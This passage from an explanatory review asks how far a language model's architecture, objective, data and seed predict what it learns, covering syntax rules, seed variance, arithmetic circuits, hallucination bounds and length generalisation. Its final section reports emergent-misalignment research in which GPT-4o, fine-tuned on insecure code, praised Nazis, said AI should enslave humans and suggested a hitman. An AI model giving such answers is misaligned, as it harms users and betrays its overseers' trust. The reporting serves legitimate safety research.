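The architecture mattered a great deal, but its effect was hard to predict from its designers' intentions. An LSTM variant designed to favour nested structure also scored 5%. A network whose computation followed each sentence's correct grammatical tree, supplied by the researchers, scored 99%, but it scored 5% when given the wrong trees.

The preference for move-main did not carry over to other grammar. In a second task, networks had to put "my zebra by the yaks swam" into the present tense. Every network without a supplied tree, including those that had followed move-main, overwhelmingly matched the verb to the nearest noun and wrote "swim" rather than "swims". Even for questions, the architecture did not always decide the outcome. In one design, the share of questions in which the network moved the main auxiliary ranged from 17% to 90% across runs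 that differed only in random seed.

*Transformers Generalize Linearly* (2021) found that transformers strongly tended to learn rules based on word order. In 2023 Murty and colleagues trained transformers for much longer and found that the models eventually learned rules based on grammatical structure. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, traced the disagreement to the training objective. The earlier studies had scored the network only on the question it formed from a sentence, while Murty's team had scored it on every token, including those of the original sentence.

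Ahuja and colleagues compared five training objectives on five grammatical tasks. Only ordinary next-token prediction did well on all five. On English questions it averaged about 75% over five seeds, with some seeds reaching 100% and others falling well short. GRUs also learned the move-main rule with this objective, but not with one that scored only the output. Since the objective is part of the design in the narrow sense, this is good evidence that the design can make a network more likely to learn one rule than another.

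Why it does so is less certain. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that a grammar with nested phrases is the simpler description when a network has to predict whole sentences. They compared grammars on simplicity and fit, and found that transformers tended to learn the structural rule where the nested grammar scored better, but failed to learn it in a case where that grammar did not.

The same team also found that a network can contain more than one rule. They took a partly trained transformer that gave the right first word for 30% of the test questions, and switched off some of its attention units without changing any other weights. With one set of units switched off, the network scored 100%. With a different set switched off, it scored 0% on the test questions but still answered every question of the familiar kind correctly. When the researchers added 10,000 examples that fitted only move-main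 to the original 100,000, they could no longer find a part of the network that followed move-first.

### Sentences that tip the rule

Adding questions that rule out move-first is an obvious way to get a model to learn move-main, but training data can affect which rule it learns even without such questions. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) used a dataset in which the model turns some sentences into questions and copies others. They changed only the sentences to be copied.

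The result depended on centre-embedded sentences, in which a clause interrupts the main clause, as "that has barked" does in "The dog that has barked can run". In right-branching sentences, such as "The dog can see the cat that has eaten", the extra clause comes at the end. The researchers trained small transformers from 50 random seeds on each version of the data, and every model scored 100% on new questions of the familiar kind. Without centre-embedded sentences to copy, none of the 50 learned move-main. When all the copied sentences were centre-embedded, the models strongly favoured it. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the demands of next-token prediction. In right-branching sentences, a model can usually match a verb to the noun just before it, but in centre-embedded ones it has to keep track of the subject across the interruption.

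Mixed data made the outcome less predictable. With 10% right-branching sentences, for example, the runs that settled ended near either 100% or 0% on the test questions, while others kept swinging between the two. In the runs that kept swinging, the model's answer to a new kind of question depended on when training stopped. An ordinary test would not have revealed this, because accuracy on familiar questions stayed steady.

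The variety of sentences also mattered. When the copied centre-embedded sentences covered fewer than five grammatical structures, models handled those structures correctly but could not extend the rule to others. With 50 or more structures, models reliably learned move-main. Training was unstable between those two levels.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes a similar effect. During training, particular tokens always filled particular roles in a pattern, and the test reversed these roles. Models trained with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed because they had learned which tokens go where, while models trained with a larger vocabulary had learned the rule and did well.

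These results favour the wide sense of design knowledge, since someone who knew the proportion of centre-embedded sentences could often have predicted which rule a model would learn. But Qin and colleagues already knew which two rules to look for, and their language had only 72 words. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) trained transformers on real text without direct evidence for the rules it tested, and the results were mixed. The models scored above chance overall after only 10 million words, but on questions containing some kinds of clause they were still close to chance after 100 million.

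### Why a low loss does not choose the rule

The no-free-lunch theorem explains why the examples alone could not have settled the choice between move-first and move-main. If either rule could be correct for each of three new sentences, there are eight possible answer keys. Whatever a network answers, it gets all three right under one key, two right under three keys, one right under another three, and none right under the last. Its average is 1.5, the same as answering by coin flip. In general, if every possible answer key for unseen inputs is equally likely, all learners do equally well on those inputs on average. Teney and colleagues draw the usual conclusion that no learning method can be best at every task.

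Real languages are not random, so some learners do much better on them than others. That advantage must come from something other than the examples, such as the architecture, the objective or the starting weights. The theorem therefore supports the claim that design matters, but it doesn't show which rule a given design favours.

Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that even the lowest possible loss on new text is not enough to pick out the right rule. They trained a transformer on strings like "aabb", as in Neptune's example. A string such as "abaa" never occurs in such data, so how a model continues it affects neither the training loss nor the test loss. The transformer continued such strings so that the numbers of a's and b's matched in 43.7% of cases, averaged over 20 seeds. The researchers then trained two more versions with an extra objective, which pushed one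 towards matching numbers and the other away from them. All three versions reached the same minimal test loss, but they differed widely in how often the numbers matched.

In real text, hardly any prompt is impossible, but many are so rare that they barely affect the loss. If two models' losses differ by 5 nats on a kind of prompt that accounts for one token in ten million, that adds only 0.0000005 nats to the difference in their average losses. Reizinger and colleagues proved a related result about in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. They showed, for a simplified mathematical model of text, that a model with this ability and another without it can have losses that are arbitrarily close.

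The proof shows that such twins exist, but not that training produces them. To find out whether it does, researchers have to run the same training recipe more than once.

### The same recipe with different seeds

Machine-learning researchers also use a term related to underdetermination, underspecification. A whole training recipe is underspecified when it can produce models that do equally well on tests but behave differently in use. The term became common after D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) treated underspecification as a general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*.

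An early demonstration used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned it 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs used the same pretrained BERT and the same examples, and differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small added classifier. On the standard test, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

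The researchers then tested the models on sentence pairs designed to catch the shortcut of answering "yes" whenever the second sentence reuses the words of the first. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". The models' accuracy on such pairs ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis by Juneja and colleagues, which found that models relying on the shortcut and models using grammar were in separate regions of the loss landscape, so they had learned different solutions rather than better and worse versions of the same one.

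The seed made little difference on passive sentences, however. All 100 models scored between 0% and 4% when asked whether "The senators were helped by the managers" implies "The senators helped the managers". Someone who had tested a single model could have predicted how the other 99 would do on passives, but not on swapped subjects and objects.

The pattern seen in BERT, a small and old model, has also appeared in recent work on speech. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) adapted a speech model six times, changing only the random seed, which determined the order of the data and which units were temporarily switched off during training. On new recordings of the same kind as the training data, the six models' word error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On a different collection of recordings, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model with the lowest error rate on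 the first set had the highest on the second.

For some abilities, models that differ only in their random seed mostly either succeed or fail, with few in between. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but someone who trained only one model at each size might have seen a sudden jump and wrongly concluded that the ability requires a certain size.

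They found the same split in a real language model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Since retraining it from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, they reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values 80 times and trained it further each time. One-tenth of the training text came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Some copies of the model with 0.5 billion weights scored close to 0% because they did not answer in the required format, while others scored 25% or more. All 80 copies of a model three times as large scored around 25%, the level of guessing, or higher. The copies differed mainly in whether they followed the format, and resetting two layers is a much milder change than starting again, so the experiment provides little evidence about how far full pretraining runs would differ.

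### Pretraining is steadier on average than answer by answer

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared fifty pretraining runs of the Pythia models, with ten random seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average scores at each size were very similar across seeds. Only two runs stood out, both at the largest size, and in both the loss had spiked during training.

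Individual answers varied more. To compare them, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular options, two guessers would agree 25% of the time, and two models with a κ of 0.5 would agree 62.5% of the time. Two runs can therefore have almost the same score and still differ on more than a third of their answers. These models were weak and must often have been guessing, so a stronger model might be more consistent.

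There is some evidence that the design would settle which pattern is learned. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models with different seeds gave each next token. The models became more alike early in training, then moved apart, and later slowly came back together. Larger models came back together faster, and the smallest never did. The models also agreed more on frequent tokens and function words, such as "the" and "of", than on rare tokens and content words. The answer to a factual question is usually a content word, and often a rare one, so models may agree less on such answers.

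### Two ways to add on a clock

Two models can also give the same answers by different methods. The clearest case is the small transformer that learned to add hours on a clock. Nanda and colleagues worked out its method in 2023. The network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds the angles. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, the position of 2. The network stores an angle α as its cosine and sine, and combines two angles by multiplication:

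cos(α + β) = cos α · cos β − sin α · sin β

It uses several circles, on which the numbers go round at different speeds, and gives the answer that fits them best.

Later that year, Zhong and colleagues found another method in closely related networks. They named it Pizza, and called the method of adding angles Clock. A Pizza network averages the two positions instead of multiplying. On the clock face, the midpoints between 9 and 5, between 0 and 2, and between 11 and 3 all lie on the straight line through 1 and 7. Every pair that adds up to 2 on the clock has its midpoint on this line, so the network can determine the sum from the line alone.

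Unlike Clock, Pizza has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 10 and 4. Their midpoint is the centre, which lies on all the lines, so the network has to rely on its other circles. Its output is therefore less certain for some pairs than others, although it can still get every sum right.

The architecture helps explain which method appears. Zhong and colleagues found Clock in transformers with ordinary attention, and Pizza in transformers whose attention always gave equal weight to both numbers. Equal weights can only average the two positions, while in ordinary attention the weights depend on the input, which gives the network a way to multiply. But small changes to other settings or to the starting weights could also switch the method, and some networks used both at once. Nobody had described Pizza until researchers examined the internals of networks that use it, although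 its connection to equal weights is easy to see now.

The table of sums is finite and both methods can complete it, so someone who only needs correct sums can ignore the difference between them. The difference would matter to someone who wanted to edit the network or to know when it was close to making a mistake.

### Do networks end up alike?

Simon and colleagues count evidence that networks end up alike in favour of a general theory. Some of that evidence compares language models with vision models. Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that capable networks are converging on a shared way of representing the world. They tested this by comparing which items are close together in each network's representations. For example, if a vision model's ten nearest neighbours for a picture of a cat include four of the ten that a language model has for the picture's caption, the overlap is 40%. By this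 measure, better language models overlapped more with vision models.

Gröger and colleagues object that larger networks can score higher on common similarity measures merely because they are larger. When they corrected for this, the apparent convergence in overall geometry largely disappeared, but agreement about which items are near neighbours remained.

Even with that agreement, networks can still learn different rules. For example, two networks may both place "dog" near "cat" but form questions differently. In the PolyPythias runs, information about grammar and meaning was similarly easy to read from the models' internal representations across seeds, but the models agreed only moderately on individual answers.

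### Where the design narrows the outcome

The design most firmly settles which pattern a model learns when it makes a rule impossible to learn. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, single-layer transformers added numbers perfectly at the lengths they had trained on but never learned to add longer ones, regardless of width or random seed. The number of layers alone was therefore enough to predict this failure.

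It can also fix when something appears. An induction head is an attention unit that continues a repeated pattern: if "Marie Curie" occurred earlier in a text, the unit makes "Curie" more probable after the next "Marie". *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for the number of training updates before such heads emerge, where B is the batch size and C is the length of text the model reads at once:

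updates = e^13.54 · B^(−0.470) · C^(−0.589)

Doubling the batch size cuts the number of updates by about 28%, and doubling the length of text cuts it by about a third. The formula fitted well across three seeds, but the researchers got its exponents from experiments rather than deriving them from the architecture.

Seeds also matter little when the training text gives plenty of evidence for one pattern. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training configurations, with three seeds for each combination. On a learning score from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02. The gap was 0.16 or more in a tenth of the combinations, and it tended to be widest for phenomena that the models had learned less well.

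Knowing a model's design helps least in predicting which rule it will learn when the training text fits two rules about equally well and has few or no examples that distinguish them. A developer could detect this by training several copies with different random seeds and comparing them on unusual inputs, but this is too expensive for the largest models. From a single run, a developer can see which rule that model learned, but not whether another seed would have led to the other rule.

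## How well predictions from objective and architecture have fared

If a model's design explains what it learns, people who know the design should be able to predict some of its behaviour. The prediction should come before the result, because someone who already knows a result can usually find a reason for it, as Salvaggio did for the blackmail test.

### Improbable answers

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) began with three facts about a language model: it is a neural network, it is trained to predict the next word, and its training data is internet text. They asked what mistakes to expect when people use such a system for other tasks. Biologists reason about animals in a similar way. Clark's nutcrackers live on thousands of seeds they have buried, so a biologist would expect them to remember places well. They do better on tests of this memory than scrub jays,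 which depend less on stored food.

McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do worse on rare tasks than on common ones of equal difficulty, and worse when the correct answer is improbable text. They expected improbable questions to lower performance too, but by less.

They explained the reasoning with shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". Only one decoding is correct, so it should make no difference whether the hidden sentence is a likely one. But a model trained on text looks for a probable output given the input, and by Bayes' rule

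P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

The first factor measures how well a candidate sentence fits the coded message, and the second measures how common that sentence is in general. A model that had learned the cipher perfectly would give every wrong sentence a fit of zero, so the second factor would not matter. Suppose the model is a little unsure, and gives the right sentence a fit of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1. The right sentence then gets a probability of 90% if the two are equally common, but only 8% if the wrong one is 100 times as common. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a good predictor of text will tend to behave as if it multiplied the two factors, not that it actually does so.

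"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on sentences from a news site, on versions with unlikely words swapped in, and on versions with the words then shuffled. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the probable sentences from a simple cipher and 13% of the improbable ones. When reversing a list of words, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was a probable sentence and 53% if it was not.

For rare tasks, they compared pairs that take the same skill:

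| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
| Form an acronym | From first letters | 76% | From second letters | 3% |
| Calculate | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse order | 32% |

The common calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. A cipher shift of 3 is common because Julius Caesar used it. Difficulty cannot explain the cipher scores, since counting back two letters is no harder than counting back three.

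The same reasoning implies that some pairs should show no gap. Web text mentions alphabetical order about 150 times as often as its reverse, but it mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. When GPT-4 sorted numbers, it scored 82% in ascending order and 80% in descending order. In one exception, GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3 than with a shift of 13, even though 13 is by far the most common shift in the web collection that McCoy and colleagues searched. They suggest that GPT-4's training data may have differed from that collection, but only OpenAI could check this.

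McCoy and colleagues present their work as prediction followed by test, but they chose tasks on which they expected errors, and researchers had already discussed some of GPT-4's weaknesses. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports a cleaner test, because the hypotheses had by then been in print for a year. They tried the tasks on o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering.

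On the cipher task, o1-preview's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly closed. The model got 100% of first-letter acronyms and 99.9% of second-letter ones, but used far more reasoning tokens on the second-letter ones. When every word in a list began with "i", which makes the task harder, it was again substantially better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse.

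The prediction was right about the direction of the effect but did not specify its size. McCoy and colleagues say that training for reasoning should help with such tasks and that training on text should still have some effect, so either a large gap or a small one would have fit their prediction. The percentages were also measured on models from 2023 and 2024 and do not carry over to current ones. A model that can write and run a short decoding program, a remedy they mention, need not rely on probable sentences.

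### Facts that occur once

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) derived a minimum rate of these errors from the statistics of the training text.

The argument starts from an estimator that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a text mentions people's birthdays ten times: Einstein's four times, Marie Curie's three times, and those of three obscure people once each. If one of the ten mentions is removed at random, there is a 30% chance that the person it was about no longer appears in the text. By the same logic, about 30% of further birthday mentions would be about people the original text had not covered.

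No pattern in the rest of the text reveals an unknown person's birthday, so a guess is right about one time in 365. If 30% of questions are about such people, a model that always answers will get nearly 30% of all questions wrong. More weights or a better optimiser would not help. Kalai and colleagues therefore base their minimum error rate on the share of training questions that occur exactly once.

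*Innovation* (2026) sets out the assumptions on which the 2023 version of the result depends. The model must be calibrated, meaning roughly that statements to which it gives a 70% probability are true 70% of the time. Statements absent from the training text must also be about equally likely to be true, although a weaker version lets their chances differ by a fixed factor. Birthdays usually come close to meeting this second condition, but if the text gives a woman's birthday and mentions her twin brother, a model can work out his.

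By 2023 newspapers had already reported widely that models hallucinate, and invented article titles were a familiar problem. The theorem added a predicted rate of hallucination and the idea that this rate should differ between kinds of fact. That idea fits the observation that models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong. Miao and Kearns followed up in 2025 with an empirical study of hallucination, calibration and the share of facts seen only once in training.

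Developers can also get below the minimum by changing what counts as a good answer, since a model that says "I don't know" makes no false statement. The K2 Team did this when it scored an admission of ignorance at 0.25. The minimum therefore applies to a pretrained model that answers every question, and a chatbot's error rate also depends on its later training. The minimum also doesn't cover every kind of error. Kalai and colleagues attribute miscounted letters to a poor model, and repeated conspiracy theories to the data.

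To calculate the minimum for a real model, someone would have to count the facts of each kind that occur once in trillions of tokens. A training recipe does not include these counts, even if it names every source.

### Longer inputs

The best-known predictions from architecture are about whether a model can handle inputs longer than those it trained on. A person who has learned to copy a list of ten numbers can copy a list of a hundred, but transformers generalize this way only on some tasks. To predict which, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, use RASP-L, a small programming language made of operations that suit a transformer. They conjecture that a transformer trained on short inputs is likely to handle longer ones if a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length.

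A model that learns to copy short lists without repeats should also be able to copy longer ones. To copy the list 7, 2, 9, 4, the model can write 7, find the earlier 7, and write the number that followed it, 2. It then finds the earlier 2 and writes 9. Induction heads do this, and the procedure works as well for a thousand numbers as for four because it doesn't depend on the list's length.

The procedure fails on the list 7, 2, 7, 4. After writing the second 7, the model finds two 7s in the original list, one followed by 2 and the other by 4, and the procedure gives it no way to choose between them. The model could instead track position and copy the fourth item into the fourth place, but a model trained only on lists of up to 20 items was never trained on the 50th place.

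Parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of 1s, should not transfer to longer strings either. Attention that gives equal weight to every position computes an average. In a string of 10 digits, each additional 1 raises the average by 0.1, so a network can learn which averages mean "odd". In a string of 1,000 digits, each additional 1 still flips the answer but raises the average by only 0.001, so the network would have to tell 0.500 from 0.501.

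*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) summarises experiments in which transformers generalised to inputs longer than those in training on some tasks but not others. They succeeded at counting, sorting, finding the most frequent item and copying lists without repeats, but failed at addition, parity and copying lists with repeats.

Zhou and colleagues describe their conjecture as "consistent with" these experiments, which leaves open whether any of the results helped to shape it. They provide better evidence by using the conjecture to improve their results on parity and addition, achieving what they call the first strong length generalisation on either task by transformers trained from scratch. They also describe a case that their theory predicts correctly and a rival theory gets wrong.

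*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) objects that training won't necessarily find the short program, because a large transformer with random weights mixes many computations chaotically. The negative predictions for addition, parity and copying with repeats have another weakness, which is that nobody knew of a suitable program but someone might still find one. The conjecture also applies to tasks rather than individual training runs. In Zhao and colleagues' addition experiments, runs could succeed or fail depending on the seed.

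Theorists have since tried to replace the conjecture with proofs, beginning with Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. The data may matter as well as the task. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) is subtitled "A Few Long Strings can Beat Many Short Ones".

### Average loss and the order of skills

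Developers rely most on scaling laws, which forecast a model's average loss on new text. For a model with N weights that trains on D tokens, a common form is

L(N, D) = L∞ + a · N^(−α) + b · D^(−β)

L∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its dataset became. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. If α were 0.3, for instance, ten times as many weights would halve the middle term. Researchers fit the constants to small training runs and then calculate the loss of a larger one in advance, so the forecast depends on earlier models and not on the design alone.

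A forecast of a model's loss does not show what the model will be able to do. Suppose a model can learn 1,000 separate skills, and learning each one lowers the loss by 0.001 nats. The loss falls smoothly by a total of one nat, and the curve looks the same whether the model learns French before or after arithmetic. Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that real scaling curves arise in roughly this way, as a model learns many small skills one at a time.

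Researchers can also predict which kinds of text will be hard to learn. In *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models*, Someya, Svete and colleagues (2025) scrambled English text in reversible ways. One method puts the even-numbered words first, so that "The dog can run" becomes "dog run The can". No information is lost, so an ideal learner would do as well as before. But the last few words are now less useful for guessing the next one. Someya and colleagues expected this to make a language harder to learn, and both transformers and LSTMs did get worse as the last few words became less useful.

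Other researchers had already found that scrambled English is hard for language models, so this result partly explained a known finding. Probably no one would have predicted it from the architecture alone, either. Attention can compare a word with any earlier word, however distant, so someone reading the formula might have expected scrambling to do little harm.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, asked whether models learn skills in a predictable order. They wrote 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 that chain simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested copies of ten models saved during training, with 410 million to 13 billion weights, and noted when each model first reached 80% accuracy on each task.

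Rank correlation measures how closely the order of skills in one model matches the order in another. It is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. With five skills, swapping first with second and third with fourth gives 0.8. Across the 45 pairs of models, the correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. Copying came first, and changes to word forms came before translation. Tasks with several steps tended to come last. The correlation was 0.87 between Amber, which was trained mainly on ordinary language, and Crystal, which was trained with much more code.

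Liu and colleagues also predicted that models would never learn a combined task before either of its parts. This held in 54 of 76 cases. In 19 cases, models learned the combined task before one of its parts, and in three they learned it before both.

How similar the order of learning looks across models depends on when a task counts as learned. The correlations dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues instead counted a task as learned once a model reached a set fraction of its own best score. They reasonably argue that a weak model can reach that mark without being able to do the task. But they grouped all the tasks a model never learned at the end of its order, and shared failures may make two models look more alike.

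Someone planning a new model of similar size could use this order to guess which skills will come early, though not at what point in training, and the guess would be based on observations of other models. Liu and colleagues also forecast how a model's accuracy on a combined task would develop without testing the model on that task. Their forecasts explained between 68% and 84% of the variation on average, but they relied on the model's internal activity.

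### Memory that works like a map

So far the predictions have been right at least in part. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes an expectation that turned out to be wrong. A model can only memorise facts that follow no rule, such as which city is the capital of which country. Many researchers assumed that it stores them as a lookup table of pairs, in which each name gets an arbitrary vector and the weights record which names go together.

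Noroozizadeh and colleagues tested this with an invented network of places in which many separate paths lead out from one central point. They trained a transformer on every pair of neighbouring places and on the full routes to some of the endpoints. Then they gave the model an endpoint whose route it had never seen and asked for the full route from the centre.

Only the first step is hard, because once the model is on the right line, each place has only one onward neighbour. To choose the right line from, say, 1,000, a model with a table of pairs would have to trace the route back from the endpoint link by link, without writing anything down. Training doesn't reward partial progress, so the time needed to learn this should grow exponentially with the length of the line. Earlier models had failed even on small networks when researchers gave them the links in the prompt.

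The transformer succeeded on very large networks. Its vectors formed something like a map, with places on the same line close together even if no training example had mentioned them both. The model could find the first step by picking the line nearest to the endpoint.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues rejected the usual explanations for the map. It formed even when the training contained only pairs and no routes. The model had enough capacity for a table, so it was not forced to compress. A preference for simplicity does not explain the map either. For a network of 10,001 places arranged in lines, a table needs 10,000 entries, one per link, while a map that gives each place 100 coordinates needs about a million numbers. Anyone predicting from simplicity would therefore have expected a table.

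A much simpler model with two layers learns the map just by minimising the ordinary loss, without any of the pressures that researchers had thought necessary. It is still unclear why transformers learn it too. The evidence that models can reason with such maps comes only from artificial tasks.

### Theorems about idealised models

A proof would be the strongest kind of prediction because it holds before anyone trains a model. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, prove that learning to predict one token at a time can be enough to produce text that is right over longer stretches. They imagine a small program that reads k tokens and tries to tell a model's text from real text, for example by checking whether a sum is correct.

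If the program flags the model's text more often than real text, by a margin a, then someone could use it to correct the model and lower the loss by at least

a² / (4k)

per token. Suppose the program flags 15% of the model's ten-token passages and 5% of the real ones. The margin is 0.1, and the possible improvement is 0.00025 nats. Cao and Vempala therefore train one network and then a slightly larger one. If the larger one is not better by at least some such amount, no small program can tell the first network's text from real text by more than the corresponding margin. Nobody has to know which programs to guard against.

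The theorem is about recurrent networks, not transformers. It also assumes that training finds the lowest loss possible for a network of the given size, which gradient descent is not guaranteed to do. The guarantee covers prompts from the same source as the training text, so it does not extend to the new kinds of question on which rules such as move-first and move-main disagree. For passages of ten tokens and a margin of 0.1, the theorem's limit on the model's running time is more than 10^4000 steps, even with the formula's unknown constant set to one.

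Cao and Vempala also prove that if no fast method exists for finding the prime factors of large numbers, as most mathematicians assume, then no efficient model can reliably complete sentences like "The prime factors of 49990139543 are" once the number is long enough. A person could easily write such sentences by choosing the primes first and multiplying them, but a model that writes from left to right has to start with the product.

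Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*, idealise the text instead of the network. They analyse how the error of a transformer much like those in use depends on its size, the vocabulary, and the number and length of the documents. The problem is intractable without some assumption about the text, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion three-token sequences, and a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would see the average sequence less than once.

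Kong and colleagues assume that each token's score is the sum of two parts, one for the rules of the language and one for the topic of the document. Both parts have fixed limits. If scores could only range from −2 to 2, the most probable token would never be more than about 55 times as probable as the least probable. In English, though, "was" is vastly more likely than "attacked" after "Yesterday, the weather". They accept this limitation and say their formula is "not intended as a model to generate text". They also study only how the model predicts the last token in a document, whereas real training uses every token.

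### Trial and error

Teney and colleagues write that choosing an architecture for a given kind of data "largely relies on trial and error", though a theory of inductive bias should help with that choice. In their experiments, they compared two standard non-linear functions. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and GeLU does nearly the same with a smooth curve. GeLU worked better for ordinary language and code, and ReLU for mathematics. They learned this by training the models, and they know of no description of the two functions precise enough to predict it from. "Simplicity bias" is too coarse because it distinguishes neural networks from other kinds of learner without distinguishing between network designs.

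The right choice of non-linear functions can also change within a subject. Tailoring them raised accuracy by 1.3 points for a model that answered all 56 types of mathematics question, and by 3.5 to 7.5 points for models that each answered only one type. Researchers have matched designs to data in a principled way for small logical functions and a few other simple settings, but not for the mixtures of text that language models train on.

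### Broad kinds of error and particular mistakes

The table sorts the predictions by whether they came before the result and how they turned out.

| Prediction | Before the result? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| A larger model will have a certain average loss | Yes, from smaller runs | Reliable for loss, but not for particular skills |
| Models do worse when the right answer is improbable | Yes for o1-preview, less clearly for GPT-4 | Right direction, no size given |
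| False answers are more common for facts that occur once | After people knew of hallucinations, but with a new claim about rates | Fits famous facts; developers can lower the rate by rewarding "I don't know" |
| Tasks with a short RASP-L program extend to longer inputs | Partly | Right for the listed tasks, not for every training run |
| Combined skills arrive no earlier than their parts | Yes | Right in 54 of 76 cases |
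| Models store unrelated facts as a table of pairs | Yes | Wrong in the path-finding experiments |
| One non-linear function suits a given kind of text | Nobody had a theory precise enough | Found by trial |

The predictions that have fared best are about averages over many inputs, or about kinds of input on which errors become more likely. Proponents of learning mechanics also limit themselves to predictions of this sort. Predictions become less reliable the more closely they describe what a particular model does or how it does it.

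GPT-4's mistakes with ciphers show that the better predictions can anticipate the kind of error a model will make, but not its exact words. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 the sentence "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" in a cipher with a rare shift of 12. Their argument gave reason to expect that it would fail and produce a fluent but wrong English sentence. It answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

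Predictions from objective and architecture are most useful to developers for deciding what to test. Rare tasks, facts that occur only once in the training data and inputs longer than the training examples are good places to look for errors. Predicting the effects of fine-tuning is harder because developers usually want to know about one particular behaviour.

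## How well fine-tuning results could have been foreseen

Fine-tuning should be easier to predict than pretraining, because developers start with a finished model they can test and the dataset they add is often small enough to read. But in 2025, researchers fine-tuned a chatbot on a few thousand short programs and got a result that surprised them and most of their colleagues.

### Insecure code

Betley, Tan and colleagues call the finding in *Emergent Misalignment* "a coincidental discovery". They had been studying whether language models can describe habits picked up in fine-tuning. A model that had learned to write insecure code answered "No" when they asked whether it was aligned with human values.

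Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the reply is only a program with a security hole. Nothing in the examples mentions security. In one, the user wants a function that copies a file, and the program also lets everyone on the computer change the copy.

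The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of new coding tasks, as expected. The researchers then asked it eight open questions that had nothing to do with code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. It gave misaligned (harmful or malicious) answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The fine-tuned model praised Nazis, wrote that AI should enslave humans, and advised a user who was fed up with their husband to consider a hitman. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers, and the researchers left out incoherent ones.

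The controls narrowed down the cause. The effect disappeared when the replies contained secure code, so training on code was not enough to produce it. It also largely disappeared when the replies contained the same insecure code but the user had asked for it, for instance for a class on computer security. A third set of models was jailbroken, meaning trained to comply with harmful requests. These models did not become broadly misaligned, whereas the insecure-code models did but usually still refused harmful requests. Betley and colleagues concluded that the effect depends on the intention the code suggests as well as on the code itself.

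The researchers got a similar effect by fine-tuning on lists of numbers. They first told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned" and to continue number sequences, and it often produced numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. They then removed the instruction from the data and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the sequences. The fine-tuned copy gave misaligned answers mostly when a question had the same format as the training data.

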